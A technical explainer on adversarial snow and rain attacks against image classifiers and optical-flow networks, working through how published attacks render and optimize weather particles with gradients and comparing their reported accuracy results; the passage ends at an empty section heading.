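# Adversarial snow and rain: image attacks that optimize flakes and streaks

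## How snow and rain are drawn on an image and turned into an attack

Adversarial snow and rain are attacks on computer vision systems. A program draws flakes, drops or streaks on a photograph, and an attacker adjusts them until a neural network misreads the picture but a person still recognizes the scene. Each flake, drop or streak is called a particle, and the image of all the particles, before the program combines it with the photograph, is called the weather layer. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) acknowledge in *Distracting Downpour* that nobody can control real snowfall. They use their attack to find out how badly a network can perform in bad weather, which random weather may never reveal.

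### The attack as an optimization problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong. The definition needs a limit on the alteration, since anyone can fool a classifier by painting over the whole picture. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced an attack called Snow along with several others, and in a later, much enlarged version of the paper Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues put all their attacks into one form. A drawing procedure A takes an image x and a list of numbers δ, the latent variables, and returns the attacked image A(x, δ). For snow, δ might hold the brightness of every flake. The attacker then looks for the δ that solves

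maximize L(f(A(x, δ)), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The budget ε is the distortion size. Kaufmann and colleagues actually print the formula with a minimum. This looks like a slip, perhaps left over from the 2019 version, where the attack minimized the loss toward a wrong class picked beforehand. Accuracy in their experiments falls as the optimization proceeds, and Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, write the corresponding problem for rain as a maximum.

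Attackers usually solve this problem approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random δ and computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change of δ raises the loss fastest. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, projects δ back to the nearest permitted point if it exceeds the budget, and repeats. The steps raise the loss even though the method is called "descent", because the name comes from problems where the goal is to lower it. PGD is a white-box attack because it uses the gradients of the network under attack. Stopping it too early can make a network look more robust than it is. Kang and colleagues evaluated with 200 steps, and they cite a network that had seemed robust to one kind of attack but proved much less so when other researchers ran a million steps.

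The gradient reaches δ in two stages. Backpropagation, the same calculation that trains the network, gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. The chain rule multiplies this by the effect of each latent variable on each pixel:

∂L/∂δ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · (∂x′ᵢ/∂δ)

with x′ᵢ for the i-th pixel of the attacked image. The network supplies the first factor. The second depends entirely on how the program draws its particles, and for snow and rain it can easily come out as zero.

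The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it, so calling two perturbations "equally strong" means little without naming the norm. L0 counts the nonzero entries, L1 adds up their absolute values, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest absolute value. For example, in a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, snow might brighten 100 pixels by 0.5 each, while faint noise changes all 50,176 pixels by 0.01. The snow has an L0 norm of 100, an L1 norm of 50, an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 0.5. The noise has norms of 50,176, about 502, 2.24 and 0.01. The snow, a sparse perturbation, is therefore smaller than the noise by L0 and L1 but larger by L2 and L∞.

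In weather attacks, the norm often applies to the latent variables rather than the pixels, so ε can limit different things in different papers. Kaufmann and colleagues bound δ in L2 or L∞. Where δ holds the brightness of the flakes, a larger ε allows brighter flakes but not more of them. Zhai and colleagues instead use an L0 limit to cap the number of drops. In most of their experiments, the cap is 0.5% of the pixel count, or about 250 drops on an image of the size above.

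Adversarial training is the standard defence. At every training step, the developer attacks the current images using the network's current weights, then updates those weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. This is slow, because each step contains a whole attack, and it tends to lower accuracy on clean images. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, Kang and colleagues measured 86.7% accuracy on clean images after normal training and 70.8% after training against their strongest L∞ noise.

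### Drawing the weather layer

A simple weather layer begins as a black image with bright dots scattered over it. A raindrop is typically only 1 to 2 mm across and would look like a speck of image noise from a distance if it were still, but it falls fast enough to leave a streak while the camera's shutter is open. Programs imitate this with a motion blur, which spreads each dot along a line and makes it correspondingly fainter. Schmalfuss and colleagues get the same effect by replacing each particle with K copies along its path, each at 1/K of the original strength.

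The layer then has to go onto the photograph. For a single particle, the two common rules are

addition: I′ = I + γθB

blending: I′ = I(1 − θB) + γθB

where I is the brightness of a pixel in the photograph and B is the particle's template, a small picture of its shape with soft edges. The number γ is the particle's colour, and θ sets how solid it is. Addition can only brighten. A white particle with θB = 0.5 over a grey pixel of 0.6 gives 1.1, which the program cuts to 1; blending gives 0.8. Over bright sky at 0.9, a mid-grey particle (γ = 0.5) with the same θB turns the pixel white under addition, while blending darkens it to 0.7.

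Random snow of this sort is also used to test networks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. It measures average-case robustness, which is how often a network is right when the corruption is random and chosen without reference to the network, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a budget. A network's score on each corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 scored 78% on snow, which means it made about four errors for every five of AlexNet's.

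The Python library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, with a rewritten motion blur. To make snow, the program draws a random brightness for every pixel from a normal distribution and enlarges the middle, so that grains of noise grow into flakes. It sets everything below a threshold to black and blurs the rest at one random angle per image. It then whitens the photograph somewhat and adds this snow layer twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees.

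Density (the number of particles, or their number per pixel) does not rise steadily across the five severity levels. With the settings for full-size photographs, about 9% of the random values exceed the threshold before enlargement at level 1, about 16% at level 2, 12% at level 3, and 16% again at levels 4 and 5. From level 1 to level 5, the threshold also rises from 0.5 to 0.85, so the flakes that survive it start out brighter, and the weight of the whitened photograph grows from 20% to 45%. The whitening affects even pixels far from any flake, raising a black pixel to 0.1 at level 1 and to about 0.22 at level 5. ImageNet-C snow is therefore partly a diffuse perturbation (one that changes most or all pixels), so a network's score on it depends on more than how well the network copes with flakes.

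### What an attacker can adjust

An attacker can search for the most damaging snow by changing the position, direction, length, size, brightness and density of the particles. Benchmark designers set much the same quantities by hand. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, makes rain heavier by increasing the number of groups of streaks from 200 to 700 to 1,000 and letting less of the scene's light through. It makes snow heavier with denser, larger flakes and lower contrast. An attack instead uses the network's loss to choose the values. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their optimized attacks caused large drops in classifiers' accuracy, while versions with randomly drawn latent variables did moderate harm, about as much as common corruptions do.

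Gradient-based optimization works much better for some of these quantities than for others. It works easily for brightness because, in both formulas above, a small change in θ changes the pixels under the particle in proportion. Direction and length act through the blur, and size acts through the scaling of the template, so they also change pixel values gradually if the program interpolates between pixels. Density is a whole number of particles, so it can't change gradually. Attackers can fix it in advance or cap it, though an optimizer that can dim a flake to nothing can still effectively remove it.

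Position is the hard parameter to choose, and it seems to matter a good deal. *AdvRain* (2023), a raindrop attack, compared placements picked by the attacker with random ones. One random arrangement lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3%, and the chosen arrangement lowered it by 60%. Random arrangements varied, so the 3% is an example and not an average, but the gap is wide.

Suppose a program draws a bright dot on the pixel nearest to horizontal position u. For every u between 11.5 and 12.5, the dot lands on pixel 12 and the picture is the same, so the derivative of the picture with respect to u is zero. At 12.5 the dot jumps to pixel 13, and the derivative does not exist. The network's gradient may well show that pixel 13 is a better place for the dot, but the chain rule multiplies that gradient by the zero derivative, so PGD never moves the dot.

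The simplest method is to scatter the flakes at random, leave them in place and optimize their brightness, as Kang, Kaufmann and their colleagues do in Snow. Zhai and colleagues also scatter drops at random, then adjust the drops' intensity and the direction and blur of the streaks.

Another option is to draw soft particles that can slide. If the dot sits at u = 12.3, the program gives 70% of its brightness to pixel 12 and 30% to pixel 13. A small move to the right now shifts a little brightness from one pixel to the other, and the gradient is

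∂L/∂u = b(g₁₃ − g₁₂)

where g₁₂ and g₁₃ are the effects of the two pixels on the loss. The dot moves toward the pixel where brightness does more harm. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) optimizes snowflake positions with a differentiable renderer, a drawing program that passes gradients through to its inputs. Schmalfuss and colleagues extended that work to rain, sparks and fog, using bilinear interpolation, the two-dimensional version of the same sharing-out. Both attack optical flow, the estimate of how each pixel moves between two video frames, so their loss compares motion fields and not class labels. The gradient is still short-sighted. It compares neighbouring pixels and carries no news of a much better spot fifty pixels away. In *Distracting Downpour* the optimized particles in fact ended up close to where they began, though the loss there also penalizes long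 shifts, so short sight need not be the whole explanation.

An attacker can also search for effective settings without using gradients. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026), which targets vision-language models, does this for raindrops and lighting because their gradients are unstable. It uses CMA-ES, which draws a random batch of candidates, ranks them and shifts the next batch toward the best. This kind of search can handle jumps in position, but it requires rendering and testing many images, and the number of images tends to grow with the number of particles to be placed.

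A few attacks don't fit these descriptions neatly. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) puts patches of snow on selected regions of a sign. *fakeWeather* (2022) follows fixed patterns and treats a snowflake as a single pixel. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) produces its drops with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate real images.

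| Attack | What it optimizes | What it leaves random or fixes in advance | Task | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Kang and colleagues | Brightness and direction of flakes | Random positions | Image classification | 2019 |
| Snow, later version, Kaufmann and colleagues | Brightness of individual flakes | Positions stay where the scatter put them | Image classification | 2019, revised later |
| Adversarial rain, Zhai and colleagues | Drop intensity, streak direction, blur weights | Random initial scatter of drops | Image classification, object detection | 2020 |
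| *fakeWeather* | Nothing against the target network | Fixed patterns; one pixel per snowflake | Image classification | 2022 |
| *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* | Snowflake positions | Random starting positions and flake shapes | Optical flow | 2022 |
| *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss and colleagues | Shifts in position, colour, transparency | Random starting positions; fixed fall motion and shapes | Optical flow | 2023 |
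| *AdvRain* | Raindrop positions | Random placement only in the natural-rain comparison | Image classification | 2023 |
| AdvRD, Liu and colleagues | Raindrop images from a generative network | Overall statistics stay close to real raindrop images | Image classification | 2023 |
| *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* | Region of the sign that the snow covers | Look of the patches, from generative models | Traffic sign classification | 2025 |
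| *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* | Raindrop and lighting parameters | Random draws of candidates during the search | Vision-language tasks | 2026 |

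## Snow with random positions and optimized brightness

The Snow attack, which scatters its flakes at random and doesn't move them afterward, has two versions. Kang and colleagues published the first in 2019, and Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt the attack for the 2023 version of the paper. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) still uses Snow, both to train some networks and to test networks trained against other attacks.

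### The 2019 version

The original attack optimizes the direction of the flakes as well as their brightness. The flakes can fall at several angles in the same picture, unlike the random snow in ImageNet-C.

Kang and colleagues write that making such snow differentiable and fast to draw depends on using an exponential distribution for the flakes' intensities. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that this avoids the brightness threshold used in the ImageNet-C program. A pixel well below that threshold stays black when its underlying number changes slightly, so PGD can't optimize it. An exponential distribution gives many faint values and a few strong ones without a threshold. With a mean of 0.1, for example, 63% of the flakes are fainter than the mean, 5% are brighter than 0.3, and fewer than 1% are brighter than 0.5. The layer still looks like scattered flakes on black, but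 each flake's brightness changes whenever its underlying number does.

The distortion size ε affects Snow less directly than it affects attacks with norm-bounded noise. For noise, Kang and colleagues make the step size proportional to ε, since covering a larger range takes larger steps. For Snow they use √(0.001/T), where T is the number of steps, because Snow's latent space is independent of ε. The attacker therefore has the same latent variables, with the same range, at every distortion size. So ε must act later, when the program turns these variables into an image, and it most likely scales how strongly the snow shows.

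The program Kang and colleagues released lets the user set ε, the number of steps and the step size separately. Its documentation lists six distortion sizes for Snow, from 0.0625 to 8. The researchers chose these based on how much accuracy adversarially trained networks kept, not on the amount of light or the area covered, so a value of 8 has no direct meaning in pixels.

Kang and colleagues reran their main comparison with 50 optimization steps instead of 200 and saw only minor changes, which suggests that the optimization had mostly converged by step 50. They calibrated Snow only for the 100-class ImageNet subset, not for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

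### The 2023 version

Kaufmann and colleagues build the snow with a convolution. The program starts from a sparse tensor, which is a grid of numbers that are nearly all zero, and passes a filter over it. The filter is a small grid of weights that gives a flake its shape. Each non-zero entry turns into a copy of the filter, and the larger the entry, the brighter the copy. If entry k has the value vₖ and lies at position pₖ, the weather layer at pixel p is

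S(p) = Σₖ vₖ K(p − pₖ)

where K is the filter. The attacker optimizes only the values vₖ. Kaufmann and colleagues no longer mention the flakes' direction among the things they optimize.

Suppose the program simply adds this layer to the photograph and no pixel gets so bright that the program has to cut it off. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂vₖ = Σₚ g(p) K(p − pₖ)

where g(p) is the effect of pixel p on the loss. This is a weighted sum of the pixel effects under the flake. The position pₖ appears as a constant, and nothing in the attack ever computes a derivative with respect to it.

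Suppose an image is a single row of pixels, the filter has weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and flakes lie at pixels 10 and 20. If brightening pixels 9, 10 and 11 raises the loss by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 per unit, the flake at pixel 10 has a gradient of 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.3, and the attacker brightens it. If the effects at pixels 19, 20 and 21 are −0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, the flake at pixel 20 has a gradient of −0.1, and the attacker dims it. Pixel 15 might have an effect of 0.9, more than twice that of any pixel under the two flakes, but the attack can't use it because no flake lies there and the attack cannot move one there.

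For ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues limit the L2 norm of the latent variables to 10, 15 or 25, which they call low, medium and high distortion. The attacker takes 100 steps of size 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the limits are 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker takes 20 steps of size 0.2. They chose the step sizes after extensive trials. Most of their attacks take little longer than ordinary PGD on pixels.

An L2 limit of 15 caps the sum of the squared changes at 15² = 225, so the attacker could change 225 flakes by 1 each or 900 flakes by 0.5 each. The change allowed per flake therefore depends on the number of flakes. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. At equal density it would have 49 times as many flakes, and the limit would have to be √49 = 7 times as large to allow the same change to each. The medium limit is only 3.75 times as large. Kaufmann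 and colleagues do not give the number of flakes or the size of the filter in their description of Snow, so a limit of 15 can't be converted into a typical brightness per flake.

The step size may matter as much as the limit. PGD under an L2 limit usually takes steps of a fixed L2 length. If it does here, 100 steps of 0.1 cover an L2 distance of at most 10, enough to change 100 flakes by 1 each or 400 flakes by 0.5 each. An attacker who started with an almost black layer could then never reach a limit of 15 or 25.

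### Selecting flakes in place of moving them

The attacker still has some control over where visible snow appears, because the optimization can brighten some of the randomly placed flakes and dim others.

Optimizing the brightness of randomly placed flakes comes closer to free placement when the flakes are denser. With d flakes per pixel, the flake nearest to a spot the attacker wants to cover is 1/(2√d) pixels away on average. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is about 5 pixels with 500 flakes and about 16 with 50. Whether 5 pixels is close enough depends on the size of the flakes and on how sharply the network's sensitivity varies from place to place.

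The L2 limit suits this kind of selection because, when the limit is small, the most damaging change adjusts each flake in proportion to its gradient. A flake with no effect on the loss is left unchanged. An L∞ limit would allow every flake the same maximum change, so the attacker would have no reason to make smaller changes to the less useful flakes.

It also helps to split the optimized change into two parts. One part raises or lowers all flakes by the same amount. The other redistributes brightness among them and leaves the total alone. Write gₖ for the gradient of flake k. For a small step in the most damaging direction, the uniform part accounts for this share of the rise in the loss:

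(mean of gₖ)² / mean of gₖ²

If four flakes have gradients of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the mean is 0.1 and the mean of the squares is 0.035. Uniform brightening accounts for 0.1²/0.035, or about 29% of the effect, and selection accounts for the other 71%. If the gradients averaged zero, selection would account for all of it. The formula only describes the first small step, and it assumes that the attacker can dim flakes. When the starting snow is faint, flakes can hardly be dimmed, so selecting flakes means choosing which ones to brighten.

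The flakes' random positions seem to have little effect on accuracy averaged over many pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight main attacks with five random seeds on a standard ResNet-50 and on one trained against L2 noise. The average accuracy over the eight attacks had a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points respectively. Snow contributes one eighth of this average, so if the attacks vary independently, the standard deviation for Snow alone can be at most about 0.8 and 0.3 points. The figure for the L2-trained network is more informative, because the standard network gets almost nothing right under Snow with any seed. The seed probably also sets the flakes' positions, and if so, most scatters give the attacker enough useful flakes. An individual picture could still be much easier to attack with one scatter than another, since an average over a whole test set hides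 such differences.

Testing many random settings is much less effective than using the gradient to find harmful ones. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a randomized grid search that tested 1,000 settings per image. Accuracy averaged 74.1% across their attacks, compared with 7.2% with the gradient-based search. They give no separate figure for Snow and do not name the network.

### Accuracy before and after optimization

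Kaufmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using four networks to test whether their attacks, when computed on one network, also work on others. ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-V2-tiny are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of a picture. ViT-small and Swin-small are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Only Swin-small had been adversarially trained against L∞ noise. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

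| Network under attack | Clean images | Unoptimized snow | Snow optimized against one of the other three | Snow optimized against this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 74.8% | 29.2–38.1% | 3.1% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 78.6% | 44.2–55.5% | 0.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 81.4% | 63.6–65.2% | 0.6% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 71.1% | 71.7% | 45.0–48.4% | 3.4% |

The unoptimized version has almost no effect. With it, ResNet-50 classifies four fewer images correctly out of 1,000, and two of the networks score slightly higher than they do without it. The general finding that unoptimized attacks do moderate harm is an average over eight attacks, of which snow is the mildest. Some of the others lower ResNet-50's average a lot. Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over the picture, reduces the network's accuracy to 6.3% even without optimization.

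After optimization, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 74.8% to 3.1%. The same snow, computed on ResNet-50, also lowers the other networks' accuracy, to 55.5% for ViT-small, 65.2% for ConvNeXt-V2-tiny and 48.4% for Swin-small. Because the attack partly transfers, an attacker without access to a network's gradients could still reduce its accuracy considerably with snow computed on a different network, though far less than in a white-box attack.

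Snow can probably push this network's accuracy below 3.1%. In their main benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues report 0.1% for ResNet-50 at medium distortion. Chance can't explain the gap, because at that rate one would expect 1 correct answer among 1,000 images, not 31. The gap is even larger for Gabor, another of their attacks, with 0.9% accuracy in the benchmark and 30.4% in the transfer experiment. The transfer runs probably used weaker settings, but the researchers do not state their distortion size.

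People cope with the snow much better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on the 200 ImageNet classes that also appear in ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions. Raters recruited online picked a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted to judge. Four people rated each image, and their majority answer was correct for 90.0% of snow images and 95.4% of clean ones. Of the eight attacks, only Glitch, which shifts colour channels within horizontal bars, led to lower accuracy than snow, at 80.2%.

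Oddly, the raters marked fewer snowy images (3.2%) than clean ones (4.2%) as corrupted or ambiguous, but they mislabeled 6.8% of the snowy images and 0.4% of the clean ones. So the snow misled some raters, who were confident enough to answer but chose the wrong label. Part of the drop in the networks' accuracy may also come from images that are harder to recognize, but this part is small. Choosing from a list is easier than the networks' task of choosing among 1,000 classes, so the human and machine percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the gap between the raters' 90% and the networks' few percent is too large for that to matter much.

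### How much of the drop comes from selection

The fall from 74.8% to 3.1% may be partly due to brighter snow overall, not just to the choice of which flakes to brighten. Both versions of the snow have random positions, but optimizing the brightnesses may also have raised their total. The unoptimized snow was probably faint, since it harmed none of the four networks, and ResNet-50 makes many errors on ImageNet-C snow. If the attack started with faint flakes and ended with bright ones, brightening flakes at random would also have caused some of the drop.

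The transfer results help to separate the effect of brightness from that of fitting the snow to a particular network. Snow optimized on one network is just as bright when tested on another, but it is not fitted to the second network. For ResNet-50, the full attack lowers accuracy by 71.7 points compared with unoptimized snow. Snow optimized against the other networks lowers it by 36.7 to 45.6 points, which is 51–64% as much. For ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, the full attack lowers accuracy by 80.8 points and the transferred snow by 16.2 to 17.8, about a fifth as much.

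If snow made for another network was about as bright as snow made for the network itself, extra brightness explains at most about half to two-thirds of the drop for ResNet-50 and a fifth for ConvNeXt-V2-tiny. The rest must come from the attacker's choice of which flakes to brighten for that network. Brightness may well explain less, because networks are likely to share some weak spots. For example, a bright flake over a dog's eye could mislead all four networks, and that effect would come from the choice of flake even though it transfers between networks.

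The assumption of equal brightness may not hold. In the OpenAI post that announced the original work, Kang and colleagues note that an attack with a large distortion budget uses it only against strong defences. In their example, the same attack distorts an image of an espresso maker more visibly when the network is better defended. The transfer results fit this pattern. Snow optimized against the adversarially trained Swin-small harms each of the other three networks more than snow from any other source. That snow may be heavier, or adversarial training may lead a network to rely on features that other networks also use, so that attacks on those features transfer better. The brightness of the finished weather layers would help distinguish these explanations, but Kaufmann and colleagues do not report it.

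In a 2019 figure caption comparing random and optimized distortions, Kang and colleagues observe that Snow's flakes become fainter after optimization. They conclude that light adversarial snow exposes a network's weaknesses better than heavy random snow. This seems to rule out brightness as the reason optimized snow is more effective. If this held generally, optimization would work by selecting flakes and turning them in the right direction, while using less light.

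The remark is based on example pictures, not on a measurement of brightness over a test set. The pictured snow also started out heavy, so the optimization had plenty of light to remove. The 2023 snow started out so harmless that there was probably little to remove and much to gain from adding light. The 2019 attacker could also adjust direction, so the fainter flakes did not succeed by their brightness pattern alone. And if the pictured network was undefended, the observation about the espresso maker suggests that the snow would be light anyway, since the attacker would not have needed more. Both accounts can be true, since optimization may dim heavy snow and brighten faint snow, in each case moving the light to where it does the most harm.

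Randomly shuffling the optimized brightnesses among the same flakes would show how much selection contributes to the drop in accuracy. The positions, number of flakes and total brightness would stay the same, but the bright flakes would no longer be matched to sensitive places. If ResNet-50's accuracy returned to nearly 75%, selection was responsible for almost the whole drop. If it stayed near 3%, the snow had become bright enough to do damage anywhere. Neither version of the paper reports such a test.

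## Rain streaks grown from random noise

Zhai and colleagues published their rain attack in 2020 and revised it in 2022. As in Snow, the program scatters bright points at random and the attacker adjusts their brightness, but here each point grows into a streak, and the attacker can also change the streaks' direction. Zhai and colleagues compare the optimized rain with ordinary rain that covers the same area.

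### How a point becomes a streak

To imitate the streak that a drop leaves while the shutter is open, the program begins with a black image containing a few bright pixels, which can be called seeds. It shifts this image along a straight line in small steps and adds up the shifted copies. Zhai and colleagues use the letter N both for the image of seeds and for the number of steps. With Z for the image of seeds and M for the number of steps, the rain layer at pixel p is

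R(p) = Σᵢ kᵢ Z(p − iθ/M), with i running from 1 to M

Here θ is the total shift, with a horizontal and a vertical component, and copy i is shifted by i/M of that amount. (In the blending formula for single particles, θ meant opacity.) The kernel weight of copy i is kᵢ. The program then adds R to the photograph.

Suppose a seed with the value 0.8 lies at pixel 5 of a row, the shift is 3 pixels, and the three copies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The copies brighten pixels 6, 7 and 8 by 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, making a short streak that fades toward one end.

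The light in the whole layer adds up to

Σₚ R(p) = (Σᵢ kᵢ) · (Σ_q Z(q))

provided that no streak runs out of the frame. The shift θ does not appear in this formula, because a longer shift spreads the same light over more pixels. More seeds add both light and area, longer streaks add only area, and larger weights add only light.

Most of the same researchers had already used this construction on whole photographs. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) shift the main object and the background by separate amounts and average the copies to produce motion blur. The copies' weights must add up to 1, or the photograph would become brighter or darker overall. A rain layer on a black background doesn't have this constraint, so the sum of the weights can control the brightness of the streaks.

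The blur attack's usual settings allow a shift of up to 0.4 of the image size, in 15 steps. On an image 299 pixels wide, the largest shift is about 120 pixels, which puts the copies 8 pixels apart. This works for a photograph, whose large shapes overlap their own copies, but a one-pixel seed would become 15 separate dots. Continuous streaks need steps of about a pixel, or seeds several pixels across. With 15 steps and one-pixel seeds, the longest unbroken streak is about 15 pixels, or 5% of the image width.

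Real streaks are less regular. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) explains that drops oscillate as they fall, which complicates how they catch the light. Unequal kernel weights can imitate a streak that brightens and fades along its length, but if all streaks share one set of weights, they all brighten and fade in the same places, unlike real streaks. Liu and colleagues complain that adversarial weather, including this rain, often looks unnatural, and they blame either simple weather models or too much focus on attack strength. Zhai and colleagues consider their own rainy images realistic.

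### What the attacker adjusts in each iteration

The attacker looks for the seeds, shift and weights that solve

maximize L(f(x + R), y) subject to ‖Z‖₀ ≤ ε_n P, |θ| ≤ ε_θ, |k| ≤ ε_k

where P is the number of pixels in the image, and the bars around θ and k stand for their size. The image of seeds controls the intensity of the rain, meaning how many drops there are and how strong each one is. The shift controls direction and length, and the kernel weights control brightness. These controls overlap somewhat. Doubling every seed and halving every weight leaves the picture unchanged, so a limit on the weights only limits the brightness of the streaks if the seeds have a maximum value too.

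The attack runs for 20 iterations. In each one, the attacker draws the rain, computes the gradients for the seeds, the shift and the weights, takes a step along each gradient, and brings any value that exceeds its limit back within it.

With g(p) again standing for the effect of pixel p on the loss, the gradient for a seed at pixel q is

∂L/∂Z(q) = Σᵢ kᵢ g(q + iθ/M)

The seed's gradient is a weighted sum of the pixel effects along the streak. If brightening pixels 6, 7 and 8 in the example above changes the loss by 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 per unit, the seed at pixel 5 has a gradient of 0.05 + 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.1, so the attacker brightens it. The same three effects determine how the weights should change. The gradient is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the middle weight and 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 for the last one, so light should move from the end of the streak to its middle. When many streaks share the weights,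 the attacker must sum these gradients over all of them.

The shift also affects all the streaks at once. Copy i moves only i/M as far as the last copy, so changing θ swings each streak around its seed. If the shift changes from 30 pixels straight down to 30 down and 10 to the right, the far end of every streak moves 10 pixels sideways and the middle moves about 5.

The attacker gains little from adjusting a direction θ that many streaks share. Suppose each of 447 streaks would do equally more harm if it turned slightly, but whether it needs to turn left or right is random. Their contributions to the gradient of θ nearly cancel, leaving a typical total of √447, or about 21, times the contribution of one streak. If each streak could turn separately, the total would be 447 times one contribution. The attacker can use the seed values to brighten one streak and dim its neighbour, so most of the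 adaptation to a particular photograph probably happens in the seeds.

Such sharing can make an attack less successful, as it did with the blur attack. Guo and colleagues fooled the classifier Inception v3 on 89.2% of images when each pixel had its own kernel weights, but the results looked close to noise. When all pixels of the object shared one set of weights and all pixels of the background shared another, the images looked like real motion blur, but the success rate fell to 65.6%.

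The rain attack cannot move its seeds. Zhai and colleagues draw them at random and then adjust their strength, so the attacker selects among existing drops, much as in the Snow attack. Changing the direction or the kernel weights does move the visible part of a streak, but that part stays near its seed, and all the streaks shift together.

The formula would also let an attacker add and remove seeds, because the gradient above is defined at every pixel, including those where Z is zero. The attacker could create seeds at the most promising pixels and delete the weakest old ones to stay under the limit. A drop could then disappear in one corner and reappear in another without crossing the pixels between them. This would avoid a weakness of attacks that slide particles, whose gradients only reflect the effect of small moves, but the attack would no longer be restricted to a random scatter.

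### Density, length and brightness

Zhai and colleagues tested their attack on Inception v3, a convolutional classifier. They used 1,000 images, each 299 by 299 pixels, from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the network gets wrong.

The limit ε_n is the largest permitted density of seeds. The table shows what three values of ε_n mean on images of this size. The distances are averages for randomly scattered seeds.

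| ε_n | Seeds per image | Distance from a chosen pixel to the nearest seed | Success rate | Images not fooled, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 89 | 16 pixels | 81.5% | 185 |
| 0.005 | about 447 | 7 pixels | 98.6% | 14 |
| 0.02 | about 1,788 | 3.5 pixels | 99.9% | 1 |

Some increase was to be expected, because an attacker can dim unneeded seeds to nothing, so a perfect optimization could never do worse with more seeds. More surprisingly, even the sparsest rain, with seeds on only one pixel in a thousand, fools Inception v3 on more than four images out of five.

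Increasing the number of seeds from 89 to 447 provides most of the possible gain. Going to 1,788 reduces the failures from 14 to 1, but this adds only 1.3 percentage points to the success rate because the attack already works on nearly all images. The remaining failures seem to have causes other than unlucky streak placement. If each group of 89 streaks had an independent 81.5% chance of fooling the network, five groups would all fail on about 0.02% of images (0.185⁵). The observed failure rate at 447 seeds is 1.4%, about 60 times as high.

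An attacker with 1,788 seeds has more places to choose from but can also make the whole picture brighter, and the density results do not separate the effect of better selection from that of added light. Testing random rain at each of the three densities would help separate them.

Changing the length of the streaks is a cleaner experiment in this respect because the total light stays the same. Longer streaks let the attacker change pixels farther from a seed, but they also average over pixels with opposite effects. If the effects of neighbouring pixels were independent and averaged zero, the average over a streak of 16 pixels would typically be a quarter as large as the effect of a single pixel. Long streaks should therefore work best when they run along long regions that the network is sensitive to, such as the edge of an object.

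In the blur attack, success rose gradually as Guo and colleagues allowed longer shifts and more kernel weights, and it was highest when the motion ran at around 45 degrees. A longer shift destroys more of the photograph's detail even without optimization. Length may matter less for rain streaks, because the pixels between them stay intact.

A recent paper, *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, gives a better idea of what brightness can do alone. Its attack targets models that match images with text. In the first stage, the rain pattern is fixed and the attacker can change only how strongly it shows, by blending it into the photograph with a weight between 0.02 and 0.7. This stage fooled one of the models, Meta-CLIP, on at most 12.7% of images. In the second stage, the attacker also searches over the density, length, width,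 direction, intensity and blur of the drops, along with patches of light, and the success rate reached up to 57.7%.

The attack penalizes large changes to the picture, which limits the rain's brightness, so the low figure for the first stage does not show that brighter rain is harmless. In the second stage, the lighting also contributes. The full attack lowered Meta-CLIP's accuracy by 56 points, compared with 45 without the lighting and 17 without the raindrops at several scales. Still, most of the damage came after the attacker could change more than the strength of one fixed pattern.

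This newer attack optimizes the rain's density, which Zhai and colleagues cap in advance. However, it describes the rain with six numbers that apply to all the drops. An attacker can make the rain denser or change its angle, but can't separately control a drop that crosses a dog's eye. Zhai and colleagues' attack has a separate value for each of several hundred seeds.

### Optimized and ordinary rain of equal area

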